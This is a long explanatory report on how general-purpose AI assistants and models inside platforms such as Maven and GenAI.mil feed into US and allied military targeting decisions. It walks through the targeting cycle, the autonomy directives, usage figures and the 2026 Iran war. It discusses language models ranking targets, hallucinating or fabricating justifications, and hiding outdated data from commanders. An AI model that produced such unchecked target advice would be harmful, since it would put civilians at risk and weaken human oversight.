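# General-purpose AI assistants as informal decision support in military and lethal contexts

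## Targeting, decision support and general-purpose assistants

General-purpose AI assistants are chatbots that use large language models and are sold for any kind of work. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Military staffs use them for routine paperwork and for questions related to what their forces attack. Nobody designed these products as weapons, and most rules about weapons do not mention them.

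In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an officer on a headquarters staff has forty intelligence reports about one stretch of coast and a planning meeting in two hours. She pastes the reports into an assistant and asks which sites matter most to the enemy's air defenses. A minute later it returns eight sites ranked by importance, with a sentence of reasoning for each, and she takes the list into the meeting.

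The assistant in this case has no munition and no link to one, so it is not a weapon, and the officer can throw the list away. But its work differs from ordinary office work because analysts will now spend their hours on those eight sites and may ignore a site that came ninth. If a strike follows weeks later, the list will have influenced where it lands. This is close to real use. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, systems like Claude and ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets in conflicts such as the 2026 war in Iran.

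Much of the evidence comes from the United States. The Department of Defense uses "Department of War" as a secondary designation under an executive order of September 5, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Both names and "the Pentagon" refer to the same department.

### How a language model produces an answer

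A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Given the tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the model computes P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). Software then picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. Generating a page of text takes several hundred of these steps.

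Developers set a model's parameters in two broad stages. They first adjust them until the model is good at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. They then train it further on examples of good answers, ratings of answers, and problems with checkable solutions, which turns the text predictor into a model that follows instructions.

The officer's forty reports become part of the sequence x₁, …, xₜ. The answer therefore draws on both the pasted text and whatever regularities about radars, coastlines and military prose the model learned in training. A reader cannot tell from the wording alone which source a given sentence came from.

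A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The procedure above can produce one because the model's output is a likely continuation, which is often true but need not be. Suppose none of the reports gives the date a certain radar was last observed. Paragraphs about radar sites usually mention whether the radar works, so "operational" is a probable next word even if the radar is no longer there. Further training can make a model more likely to write that the date is missing, and current assistants can search documents and work through intermediate steps before they answer. These measures reduce errors but do not eliminate them.

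CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that language models can fabricate justifications as well as facts. Fabricated justifications may be the worse problem for the officer, because she would naturally check the ranking against the sentence of reasoning under each site.

*Measuring the Machines that Kill* describes how an assistant can hide gaps and outdated information without inventing anything. On a database screen, a reader can see that a field is empty or that an entry dates from 2013. When a language model turns the same record into a confident paragraph, both can become hard to notice. Van Roo, the paper's author, runs a defense AI company and has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone could test for this failure by planting outdated entries in a dataset and counting how many the summary flags.

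To make a purpose-built military image-recognition model, by contrast, engineers train a network on satellite or drone pictures in which people have marked the vehicles, ships and radars. The network learns to draw a box around each such object in a new picture and attach a label and a score. According to Van Roo, the models behind one US Army search system were trained on at least four million labeled military objects. Detectors of this type process more than 80 frames a second, while a language model with vision needs seconds for a single image. Because the task is fixed, testers can count misses and false alarms.

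Narrow systems can still fail in settings that differ from their training data. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model for spotting flooded buildings that was trained on pictures of Houston and might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, makes the same point about targeting algorithms, which can give confident but wrong outputs in a new environment. However, a commander can at least ask whether anyone has tested the Houston model on German towns. The equivalent question is much harder to ask about a general-purpose assistant, because users can type anything into it.

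Probasco and colleagues saw this problem in early sales demonstrations of military products built on language models. Vendors showed something like an all-purpose companion that could identify enemy units, analyze intelligence, propose courses of action and send commands to a drone. The researchers predicted that without clear boundaries around the tested tasks, operators would use such systems for untested ones. Those products were at least built for military customers, whereas an assistant for the general market starts with no military boundaries.

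### The targeting cycle

There are many steps between the officer's list and an explosion. Armed forces choose, check, approve, strike and assess targets through a formal procedure called the targeting cycle. The US version has six phases. Their names below come from a student guide that the Joint Chiefs of Staff publish for their targeting school. The last column is an inference from the kind of work each phase involves, not a record of actual use.

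| Phase | What happens | Where text-based advice can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. End state and commander's objectives | Commanders and planners turn political and military aims into effects that attacks should achieve | Summaries of orders from above; draft objectives |
| 2. Target development and prioritization | Analysts study the enemy as a system, build a file on each candidate target, check it and rank it | Summaries of intelligence; draft target files; rankings |
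| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners match weapons and other means to targets and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians | Comparisons of options; descriptions of what stands near a site |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander approves targets and the staff assigns units to them | Briefing papers and recommendations |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Units plan and carry out the attack | Digests of late reports; draft orders |
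| 6. Targeting assessment | Analysts judge whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it | Summaries of damage reports; advice on a second strike |

The officer's question belongs to phase 2, which has to reduce a great deal of reading to a short list. The US military has long recognized that mistakes in this phase are damaging. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page Pentagon manual devoted to target development alone, which warns in bold type that careless work can do strategic damage. Planners in phases 3 and 4 start from the target file, so they also inherit its errors. If a summary leaves out an observation's age, the commander will not learn it unless somebody goes back to the original report.

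Phase 5 contains a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the joint manual on targeting, covers it under "dynamic targeting", which deals with targets that appear too late for the full cycle. A mobile missile launcher is the usual example.

- **Find:** Someone detects a possible launcher. An assistant could pick a mention of it out of a stack of intercepted messages.
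- **Fix:** Analysts establish what it is and exactly where. An assistant could compare the new description with earlier reports.
- **Track:** Sensors and their operators keep it in view as it moves. Text matters little here, beyond a summary of sightings for the next shift.
- **Target:** The staff chooses a weapon, checks the attack against the law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force), and obtains approval. An assistant could summarize the rules, or the list of places that forces must not hit.
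- **Engage:** A unit fires. An assistant could draft the order, but fire-control systems do the rest.
- **Assess:** Analysts look at the result. An assistant could write up the damage, or suggest another attack.

Van Roo gives his own illustrative estimates, not measurements, of how much accuracy a language model adds, using a slightly different breakdown of the steps. He guesses that the gain is largest, at 5 to 10 percentage points, where staff filter candidates down to lawful targets, because that work means cross-checking legal opinions, rules and reports about civilians. He puts the gain at effectively zero for assigning weapons and firing. This pattern seems plausible, and it is uncomfortable because he also regards filtering as the step where failure is most lethal.

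The public manual may no longer describe current practice. In *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, Amoussou (2026) relays a Bloomberg report on internal documents, according to which the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 that gives AI a larger part in designating targets. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a company blog post, interprets the change as a move from approving each engagement in advance to supervising AI recommendations with a right of veto. That is a strong reading, and it should carry little weight until the Pentagon releases the text. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) does confirm that the service has added updates from the joint manual to its own targeting doctrine.

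### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. Probasco and colleagues exclude software that exercises physical control, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds or steering a drone swarm. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* uses a broader definition that includes software that acts on information as well as presenting it. The narrower definition suits assistants better because it focuses on the human decision.

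The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* reproduces the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system. After someone switches such a weapon on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from its operator. Weapons that a human supervisor can override also count. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Israeli Harpy drone as an arguable early case of autonomy, since from the early 1990s it could detect and destroy enemy radars by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

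The officer's assistant does not meet this definition. It arguably does part of the target selection, but it does not engage targets, and people make several decisions between selection and engagement. The directive also explicitly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Its requirements for realistic testing against an adaptive enemy and for senior review of certain weapons therefore do not apply to a chatbot that ranks radar sites.

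The officer received informal decision support, meaning advice from an assistant that shapes a military decision although nobody built, tested or formally approved the tool for that kind of decision. Support is informal because of how the tool is used, so the same model can provide both formal and informal support. Claude, for instance, is also part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting platform, as Bloomberg (2026) reported. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive reprints, call for AI capabilities with "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. An assistant that accepts any question seems unlikely to meet that requirement unless someone first writes down what staff may ask it.

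Officials often answer such worries by pointing to the human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reads the directive differently, and the text supports its reading. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise by deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. When the system is an assistant, a human nearly always makes the next decision, so the open question is how much that person checks the assistant's output. People tend to accept a machine's output too readily, which is known as automation bias.

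These definitions may change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the 2023 directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which selects targets and directs weapons should itself count as an autonomous weapon system. Even under that proposal, a system must be able to both select and engage targets, so an assistant that only writes text would probably not qualify.

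A bill from the House Armed Services Committee goes further and would make the Pentagon write guidelines for AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (June 2026). That covers much of what Maven does. It is less clear whether it covers the officer's assistant, because the assistant's makers and buyers may have intended it for memos.

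### The duties of people who plan attacks

International humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) binds the people who plan and decide on attacks, whatever tools they use. Suppose the fourth site on the officer's list is a military communications post on the top floor of an apartment building with a clinic on the ground floor.

- **Distinction:** Attackers must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military targets, and may direct attacks only at the latter. If the military unit moved out last year and nothing else makes the building a military target, they may not attack it.
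- **Proportionality:** Attackers must not launch a strike when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Silencing one minor relay would not justify bringing down a full apartment building.
- **Precaution:** Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target and to reduce the harm. Here that could mean fresh imagery, a smaller weapon, or an hour when fewer people are inside.

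All of these judgments depend on facts about the building, which a commander may know only from an assistant's summary. If the summary omits the clinic, the estimate of civilian harm will be too low, and nobody will think to choose an hour when the clinic is closed.

### Network levels

Whether the officer could paste her reports depends on which computer she was using, because the US military keeps separate networks for different levels of secrecy. Its unclassified network (NIPRNet) carries email, administration and sensitive but unclassified material. The secret network (SIPRNet) carries much operational planning, and the top secret network (JWICS) carries the most closely held intelligence. For example, ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022) has a public web page, but its appendices are on the secret network.

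Staff can use an assistant on a given network only if that network offers one, and they may not paste secret reports into an assistant on an unclassified network. But an officer can still get advice that affects a classified plan by describing the problem in general terms or working from news reports and commercial satellite images. The separation is also becoming less of a barrier as assistants spread to more highly classified networks. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, which discusses the Pentagon's assistant portal GenAI.mil, concludes that the US military is extending generative AI from open or lower-classification settings into more sensitive operational work.

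## How assistants reach military staff

The officer with forty intelligence reports could give them to an assistant through a private account, a chatbot that her own service runs, the Pentagon's official portal, or a language model inside a larger military platform. The table orders these four routes from least to most formal.

| Route | Who approves it | What staff may enter | What record remains |
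|---|---|---|---|
| Personal consumer account | Nobody in the military | Nothing classified or otherwise controlled | Chat logs at the company, none at the unit |
| In-house tool | The service or command that runs it | Depends on the tool and its network | Depends on the tool |
| Official portal | The Pentagon's leadership, after a security review | Sensitive but unclassified material | Stored chats on government systems |
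| Model inside a contractor's platform | Whoever buys the platform | Whatever the platform's network allows, which can include secret intelligence | Depends on the platform |

### Personal accounts

Military staff need only a phone to use an AI assistant through a private account. Each military service has its own rules, but DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads* reports that the services broadly favor approved government tools over public chatbots.

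Some troops have used public chatbots for administrative work. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) reports that several people in line units said they or their peers had done so, and that one official worried about military data spilling into commercial models. Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), an essay by the retired Army pilot Crispin Burke, describes leaders who use ChatGPT and similar products for evaluations, awards and memos.

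The company keeps the records of these chats. Burke notes that police can obtain them with a warrant, as they did for a soldier who had consulted ChatGPT while preparing a bomb attack in Las Vegas at the start of 2025. The officer's commander would have no copy. If the officer's ranking of radar sites turned out to be wrong, an investigator would first have to find out that she had asked a chatbot.

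The most famous example of a commander using a chatbot may not belong in this category. In October 2025 Maj. Gen. William "Hank" Taylor, who commanded the US Army's forces in South Korea, told reporters that he and "chat" had become "really close lately". According to U.S. Forces Korea's *Maj. Gen. William D. "Hank" Taylor AUSA Media Roundtable Transcript* (2025), a reporter had asked what questions he was putting to generative AI and chatbots. Taylor replied that he had been working on individual decision-making and was "trying to build models to help all of us" with personal decisions that also affect the organization and its readiness.

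He did not name a product in that answer, so "chat" could have been ChatGPT on his phone or an approved Army tool. He also did not mention a target, an operation or an intelligence report. Earlier in the session he had said that his forces regularly use AI for predictive analysis of supplies and intelligence, but he was talking about the organization and AI in general. He had also called decision-making a source of advantage on the battlefield, in reply to a question about both generative AI and equipment gaps.

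Some press coverage merged these statements. Hough (2025) reported in the New Republic article *Major General Reveals Bonkers Relationship With ChatGPT* that Taylor trusted the algorithm to make "key command decisions". Taylor's answer supports only a weaker claim, that a general with a large command was asking a chatbot how people should make decisions and saw a link between the answers and his unit's readiness.

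### In-house tools

Before the portal opened, parts of the military ran their own chatbots. The Air Force had NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network, and the Army had CamoGPT. Ask Sage, a commercial product for government customers, gave staff a choice of models. Builders of these tools usually take someone else's language model and add a military login, a security boundary and a way to search local documents.

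The document search affects how accurate the answers are. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages in a chosen collection and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. According to DefenseScoop, users of the older tools built these collections themselves or shared them within a group. A unit could therefore load only the current manuals.

Approval of these tools was inconsistent. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima in August 2023 to study generative AI. The task force issued early guidance, but in late 2024 the department announced that it would close the group. The services' policies stayed fragmented, with disputes over data ownership and purchasing. An officer who moved from one service's tool to another's could not assume that the same rules applied to her documents or stored prompts. Some of these tools also handled classified work, such as SIPRGPT,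 which is named after the military's secret network.

### The official portal

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, with a version of Google's Gemini. A pop-up on government computers included the line "I want YOU to use AI", and a senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in his office wondered whether somebody had hacked them. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes a message in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to log in and start using GenAI.mil immediately, and wrote that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day".

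The portal belongs to the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering. Its models are authorized at Impact Level 5. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes this as the highest security level for systems that store and process sensitive but unclassified data. Staff may therefore enter controlled unclassified information, which covers much ordinary military paperwork. At launch, the department prohibited uploads of personal data and offered little other guidance.

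It was also unclear at first who could see the prompts and how long the system kept them, but some of this is now clearer. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that the portal keeps persistent chat histories. OpenAI promises in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that data on the portal stays inside the government environment and does not train the company's public or commercial models. Burke adds that staff should expect no privacy from their employer on a government system, and that members of the public can request official correspondence. The military can therefore examine a record of questions put to GenAI.mil, unlike questions asked on a private phone.

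The officially approved portal was not necessarily better than its predecessors. One defense official told DefenseScoop that people were "furious" because it could do less than NIPRGPT, which the department was shutting down. The official also called Gemini's default use of stored web pages "catastrophic for accuracy". Users could switch the feature off, but nobody had trained them to look for the setting. The official spoke anonymously and may have had a stake in the older tools, but the complaint is specific and a user could easily check it. A senior Army official, by contrast, thought Gemini was one of the best models the military had provided so far.

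OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the portal. It arrived on August 31, together with Grok. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the release. Claude is absent because of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The stated purposes are mostly office work. The Department of War says that the new version, ChatGPT Mil, supports "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, policy, logistics and administration. OpenAI lists summaries of policy documents, contracting materials and compliance checklists, but its list ends with a broad entry for research, planning and mission support. The announced purpose of Grok is broader. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it is meant to make missions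 more precise across "numerous operational contexts". But the examples given are supply-chain management and market research for purchasing staff.

Lopez suggests that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". This could help when one model makes a mistake that the others do not. It would help less if the officer's forty reports contain an outdated sighting, because all three models will receive it, and their agreement may make her more confident than she should be.

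The three models run on the unclassified network, which limits how directly staff can use them in a live operation. The Pentagon plans to remove that limit. James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the department would put the most advanced models on the secret and top secret networks and into special access programs, which restrict access further (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Edwards (2026) had described a similar plan in July in *Cameron Stanley*.

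Limited computing capacity is an obstacle. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same September conference that he wanted models "fit for purpose". He meant models of the right size, to hold down computing costs, not models tested for each military use.

### How many people use GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil passed one million unique users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that an official put the total at 1.2 million in April 2026. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million by early July. In September, Mazol also put the total at 1.7 million, out of about 3 million personnel. He estimated that half a million of them used generative AI "pretty much every day".

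Other reports give figures that conflict with these. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, says the portal had 1.5 million *daily* users in June. The number comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. According to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, he said that one and a half million people were "using AI every day".

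He was probably giving the number of people who had ever used the portal. The Department of War reported that over 1.6 million personnel had used it in its first six months. If 1.5 million of them were daily users, about 94 percent of everyone who had ever tried the portal used it every day, which is implausibly high for workplace software. The number of prompts also suggests that most people used it less often. CDO Magazine reported 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by late May, or about 44 each, which is roughly two a week for somebody who joined on the first day. Mazol's half million is a much better estimate of regular use, although it is also an official's impression with no published method.

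Constantin treats the starting figure of 80,000 as the portal's number of users at launch, but Mazol described it as the number of people in the department who used generative AI before the portal, when they had what he called "homebrew, bespoke models". Mazol's version fits the history better, and if it is right, the rise from 80,000 to 1.7 million compares users of two different sets of tools.

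*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer gave that weekly figure in late September. It conflicts with the total of 1.7 million that Mazol gave within days of it, because the portal cannot have had more users in one week than it has had since it launched. Mazol may have been repeating an old total, since the figure had not changed since July and the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may have attracted many new users. Alternatively, the two million may be a count of logins or sessions. Until the Pentagon explains its method, it is safer to say that at least 1.7 million people have tried the portal and perhaps half a million rely on it.

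The counts of agents are just as imprecise. An agent on GenAI.mil is a model that a user has set up for a repeated task, with standing instructions and often a set of documents. Officials put the number at 100,000 in April. In May, Stanley told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the platform had deployed over 60,000. By June the Department of War was writing of "hundreds of thousands". Some of these totals may include drafts and abandoned experiments.

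None of these numbers measures influence on lethal decisions. A clerk who uses an assistant to write one job description counts as a user, and so does a planner who asks which bridge an enemy brigade depends on. Nearly all of the 57 million prompts could have been for award citations, and a dozen questions from one planning cell could still have affected what a force attacked. The totals also leave out private accounts and models built into other platforms.

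Michael said that the portal's figures described "the average employee", not the warfighters in Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. He also said that specialists still developed target lists "independent of AI", though AI could advise on when to strike a target somebody else had chosen. This is reassuring about the portal, but it is not completely separate from combat work. In *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, Collins (2026) reports that a task force promoting GenAI.mil has worked with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, both combat formations. Stanley's examples of useful agents include one that gives "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict".

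The Pentagon stores the chats, and Michael says it conducts case studies of how people use the portal, so it could publish a breakdown of prompts by type of task and type of unit. That would reveal far more than another record user total, and it would not require disclosing any individual question.

### Models inside other platforms

The fourth route is through a platform that a contractor builds for maps, sensor feeds and messages and connects to a commercial language model. An analyst clicks a button for a summary, and the model writes it from the platform's data, so staff may never open anything that looks like a chatbot. The Pentagon or a command approves the platform through a contract. Stanley reported that his office had cut the time for some types of award from years to as little as 45 days.

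The Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, is the most important example. Stanley counted over 50,000 users in May 2026, and by September a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000, according to a separate article by Harper. That is a small fraction of the portal's users, but they work with more sensitive material. Stanley says his teams added new sources of signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic emissions) to the platform during the 2026 war with Iran. He does not explain how Maven records analysts' questions to a language model, or whether the answers stay attached to target files.

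MIT Technology Review reported in April 2025 that Marines of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, a force of about 2,500 that spent much of 2024 on ships in the Pacific, had tried generative AI for intelligence work at sea. The tool came from Vannevar Labs, a defense technology company. Capt. Kristin Enzenauer describes one use in a passage that Vannevar Labs (2025) reproduces on its website. The software searched foreign media for mentions of the unit and summarized them, and officers presented the results to the commanders "probably biweekly".

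This was open-source intelligence about the unit's image and did not involve choosing targets. But it shows that commanders were regularly receiving summaries from a language model at least a year before GenAI.mil existed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, objected in particular to using the model to judge sentiment, meaning whether an article is friendly or hostile. She calls sentiment "a highly subjective metric" that people would also struggle to judge from media reports alone. A commander who reads that the local press has turned hostile may change how the unit protects itself, with no obvious way to tell whether the coverage has changed or only the model's classification of it.

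### Other armed forces

The evidence from outside the United States is mostly older, and it concerns models inside other systems more often than chatbots on desks.

Israel is the best-documented case. The Associated Press (AP) reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times as high as just before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Much of the use AP described was transcription and translation of intercepted communications, which intelligence staff could check against Israel's own targeting systems. An analyst who does not speak the language depends on the translation completely, and a mistranslated word can lead the analyst to suspect a civilian. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry after The Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence had stored recordings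 of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers.

Chinese institutions have instead used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A military can run these models on its own computers without the developer seeing its prompts. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for military questions and intelligence work. The underlying model was already outdated by then. In October 2025 Reuters described procurement notices, patents and research papers on projects, from vehicles to planning, that involved DeepSeek, a much stronger Chinese model. Such documents are better evidence of what the army wants to buy or build than of what its staff officers use every day.

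NATO bought its own version of Maven in the spring of 2025, and its announcement mentioned language models among the system's features. In September 2025, Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir that covers AI for decision-making, planning and targeting. Neither announcement shows how often staff query a language model or which model they use.

Stanley describes a shared digital environment in which the United States, NATO and the European Union coordinate military aid and training for Ukraine. This is evidence of common data systems, but it does not prove that Ukrainian staff use assistants in combat. Taylor said his South Korean counterparts were also running trials of AI and exchanging lessons with his command.

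### Informal use of an official tool

Suppose the officer's forty reports are unclassified and she puts them into ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil. The defense secretary has told her to use AI every day, the system is authorized for her material, and the department lists planning among the system's purposes. These facts could make the assistant's ranking seem like formal decision support.

The authorization covers data protection. It makes her reports less likely to leak, but it gives no information about how often the assistant ranks radar sites correctly. Neither does the stated purpose, because "planning" covers both a unit social event and an air campaign. Unless somebody has built, tested or approved the tool for ranking air-defense sites, her use is still informal.

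Calling this use "informal" could shift blame to an officer who was following instructions. An employer that orders its staff to use a tool daily has arguably approved whatever they sensibly do with it. The word should therefore imply no blame and mean that the use has not been tested. Those who bought the tool and told the officer to use it are best placed to test it.

Agents make it harder to separate formal from informal support. The agent that explains the law of armed conflict has a defined task, and a senior official has praised agents of its kind to Congress. Its advice is formal support if military lawyers tested its answers and approved it for a stated use, but informal if a single captain built it in an afternoon, and the next user might not be able to tell which. Informal agents could be common, since Stanley reported more than 60,000 deployed agents but training for only a little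 more than 30,000 people.

Users who spoke to DefenseScoop in December 2025 saw similar problems in more routine work. They wondered whether troops should use GenAI.mil for risk assessments at a rifle range or weather analyses before drone flights, where an error could injure someone. One senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use the portal until the Pentagon specified which workflows it was for.

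## When advice becomes part of a strike

Suppose a commander approves the fourth site on the officer's list, the communications post above a clinic, and a unit hits it three weeks after the officer's meeting. During those weeks, analysts build a target file, planners choose a weapon, and a lawyer reviews the attack. The assistant's ranking is then a small part of a long process, and judging whether it helped cause the strike takes some care.

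### Indirect contribution

An indirect contribution is an input that changes whom or what an attack hits, or when, without itself releasing a weapon. A human analyst's memo or an old map can be one. Three questions help establish whether an assistant's advice contributed to an attack and how much depended on the advice being right.

- **Would the strike have differed without the advice?** If the commander would have hit the same building at the same hour anyway, the advice did not contribute.
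- **Did a person see the underlying data?** Someone who has read the forty reports can notice that the ranking rests on an old sighting. Someone who has read only the ranking cannot.
- **Could anyone have checked the advice in the time available?** A check that takes two days is no help when the meeting starts in two hours.

It is hard to know whether an assistant's advice changed a strike, because nobody records the list that the officer would have written by herself. If she asks both ChatGPT and Grok, and both rank the same site fourth, removing either answer alone would leave the strike unchanged, so neither would seem to have contributed. It makes more sense to ask what would have happened without any of the assistants' advice. Advice can also spare a site by ranking it so low, say ninth, that no analyst ever looks at it.

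Access to the data and time to check it matter for a different reason, which is that they show whether anyone used their own judgment on the assistant's answer before the strike or just passed it along.

### Four tasks

The table applies the questions to four tasks, ordered by how close each is to the weapon. The answers describe typical conditions, and most of them could be different with a careful or careless staff.

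| Task | Would the strike differ? | Does a person see the data? | Can someone check in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning fuel supply | Rarely the target, sometimes the hour | Usually, in ordinary stock records | Yes, the arithmetic takes minutes and planners often have days |
| Summarizing reports | Possibly, if the summary drops or distorts a fact about a site | Only if the reader opens the originals | Partly: one sentence is quick to check, but finding an omission means reading everything |
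| Ranking a target list | Probably, because analysts start at the top | Often only the list and a line of reasoning | With difficulty, since a rank is a judgment |
| Producing coordinates | Yes, because the weapon goes where the numbers point | Only if someone looks at the site itself | Comparing digits takes seconds, confirming what stands there takes longer |

Fuel planning is usually harmless, but if an assistant underestimates how much fuel the tanker aircraft must carry, an attack planned for dawn might start at noon, when a clinic near the target is open. Military logistics already uses a lot of AI. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, the US Defense Logistics Agency cites over 200 use cases and 55 AI models at different stages of deployment. Many of these are presumably forecasting programs, not chatbots. RUSI cautions that equating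 logistics AI with ordinary productivity software could limit public debate about how it shapes operations.

Coordinates are at the other end of the scale. An error of a thousandth of a degree of latitude is about 111 meters, enough to move a strike from a barracks to the houses behind it. But a wrong digit is easy to find if somebody compares it with the source. A ranking of sites is further from the explosion but harder to check, because there is no document with the correct order to compare it against. The tasks closest to the weapon are therefore not always the hardest to check. Of the four tasks, ranking may be the one where a mistake is most likely to go unnoticed.

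Even perfect coordinates can lead to a strike on the wrong building if the target file misidentifies what is there. This matters for the Minab strike, discussed below.

### Language models inside Maven

Maven began by applying computer vision, or image recognition, mostly to drone footage. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the program, describes a controversial decision to expand it. A colonel on the team wanted a single digital map of the battlefield with AI built in, which she compares to an "everything app". The system now draws on more than 160 intelligence feeds, according to an NPR interview reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*.

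The time savings that officials praise began before chatbots arrived. CSET describes a demonstration several years ago in which a team of 20 from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had required about 2,000 people in 2003. The demonstration probably took place before the platform included a language model. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* dates the combination of Palantir's system and Claude to late 2024.

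Analysts can use the language model to ask questions about the map and its data. Such tools usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation, as in-house chatbots do, but they search the platform's own records. An analyst might ask which missile batteries near a strait matter most, and the model writes a ranked list with reasons. The analyst then opens some of the sites on the map and sends them for target development.

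A database filter could do part of this without a language model. It would return every record labeled "missile battery", and the same records each time. But databases seldom have a column for importance, so a model asked which records matter most has to take its standard from its training and the wording of the question. A different wording may produce a different ranking.

According to the Arms Control Association, commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. The association says the system can also review damage reports after an attack and produce a new list within minutes. The NPR guest distinguished Claude's work from the computer vision that analyzes objects on the map. Drawing on earlier conversations with others, the guest said Claude can help with "everything short of sign-off" on a target,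 including plans of action and the choice of weapons. If that is accurate, an assistant can affect phases 2 to 5 of the targeting cycle and the assessment that starts the next round.

A defense official gave MIT Technology Review a similar but more tentative description in 2026. According to a summary of the article on the news site daily.dev, the official said the Pentagon may use generative AI chatbots to rank and prioritize targets, and that people would be responsible for vetting the results. ChatGPT and Grok were candidates because OpenAI and xAI had signed agreements for classified use of their models.

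The official described a possible procedure and did not confirm that any particular strike had followed it. Still, the disclosure is important because the task is ranking, which is the hardest to vet. A person who vets eight recommended sites can confirm that they are all military, but she would have to repeat much of the analysis to learn whether the order is right or whether a better site is missing.

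### The Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and over 13,000 in 38 days. That averages about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the 38 days.

These rates don't measure how long people had for each decision, because many staff can work in parallel and, if their own side starts the war, can prepare targets long before it begins. If twenty people split the first day's 1,000 targets evenly, at ten minutes per target each person works a little over eight hours. At an hour per target, enough to read the file and look at recent images, each works fifty hours, which is too long for the first day but could be spread over the preceding weeks.

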